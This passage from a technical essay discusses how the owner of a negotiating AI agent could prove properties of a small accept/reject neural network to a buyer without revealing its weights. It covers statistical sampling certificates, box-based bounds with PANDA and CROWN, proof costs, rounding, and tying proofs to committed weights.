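The random sample in the table gives a weaker result. The buyer draws 6,000 contexts after the owner has committed to the weights, and the owner proves the margin in each. If none fails, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that the margin fails in less than 0.05 per cent of C. This is the kind of statistical certificate that Lumos produces, except that the weights stay secret. *FAIRZK* describes an earlier system that did something similar for fairness, cutting the number of inference proofs from one million to 7,600. But a buyer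 that later finds one of the remaining failures can still exploit it every time.

### A small network that only decides

The seller could instead split its agent into a language model that converses with the buyer and a small network that takes only numbers as input and decides whether to accept. Suppose this network has six inputs: the offer minus the outside option, the outside option itself, the round, whether the offer is final, the days until payment, and a rating of the buyer's reliability. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and two outputs, it has fewer than 5,000 parameters.

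Including the difference as an input makes the proof easier. Verifiers work with boxes, in which each input has its own fixed range. "The offer is below the outside option" doesn't describe a box if both numbers vary, but "the difference is between −1,000 and −1" does. With whole-number prices, the floor predicate becomes:

- for every input with a difference from −1,000 to −1, and with the other inputs anywhere in their ranges, the score of "Reject" exceeds the score of "Accept" by at least 7.6.

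PANDA's general claim has exactly this form, since PANDA can bound any weighted sum of a network's outputs over a box. For the acceptance predicate, the difference ranges from 0 to 1,000, the offer is final, and the two scores are swapped.

Of the networks that Zhong and colleagues tested, the one most like the seller's chooses actions for a lunar lander and also has 64 neurons in each hidden layer. A proof took 37 seconds to produce on one core and 1.5 seconds to check, but it covered only a small box. A single CROWN bound would probably be too loose for the seller's network, because its box is very wide and the gap between its scores must change by about 15 as the difference goes from −1 to 0. The owner could cut the region into 1,000 smaller boxes and prove the margin in each, which would take about 10 hours on one core and 24 minutes to check. Some boxes near the threshold might need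 further cuts.

Rounding is a weak point because only experiments, not a proof, link PANDA's rounded calculation to the original network. Zhong and colleagues mention a slower system, Azkaban, that accounts for rounding rigorously. For a network this small, the loss of speed may not matter.

The owner must also show that this network is the one making the decisions. FairZK's design suggests proving the property once for the committed weights, and then proving for each decision that the same weights produced it. With 5,000 parameters, the per-decision proof should take little enough computation to attach to every reply. That proof doesn't cover how the numbers reach the network, so the price still has to come from a typed field.

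Two lines of ordinary code around an unverified network could enforce the same floor and acceptance rule. The proof is more useful for properties that such code doesn't guarantee. For example, the owner might let the network decide whether to accept final offers up to 50 above the outside option, and keep that part of the policy secret. The owner could still prove monotonicity in that range, which would assure the buyer that raising a final offer never turns an acceptance into a rejection.
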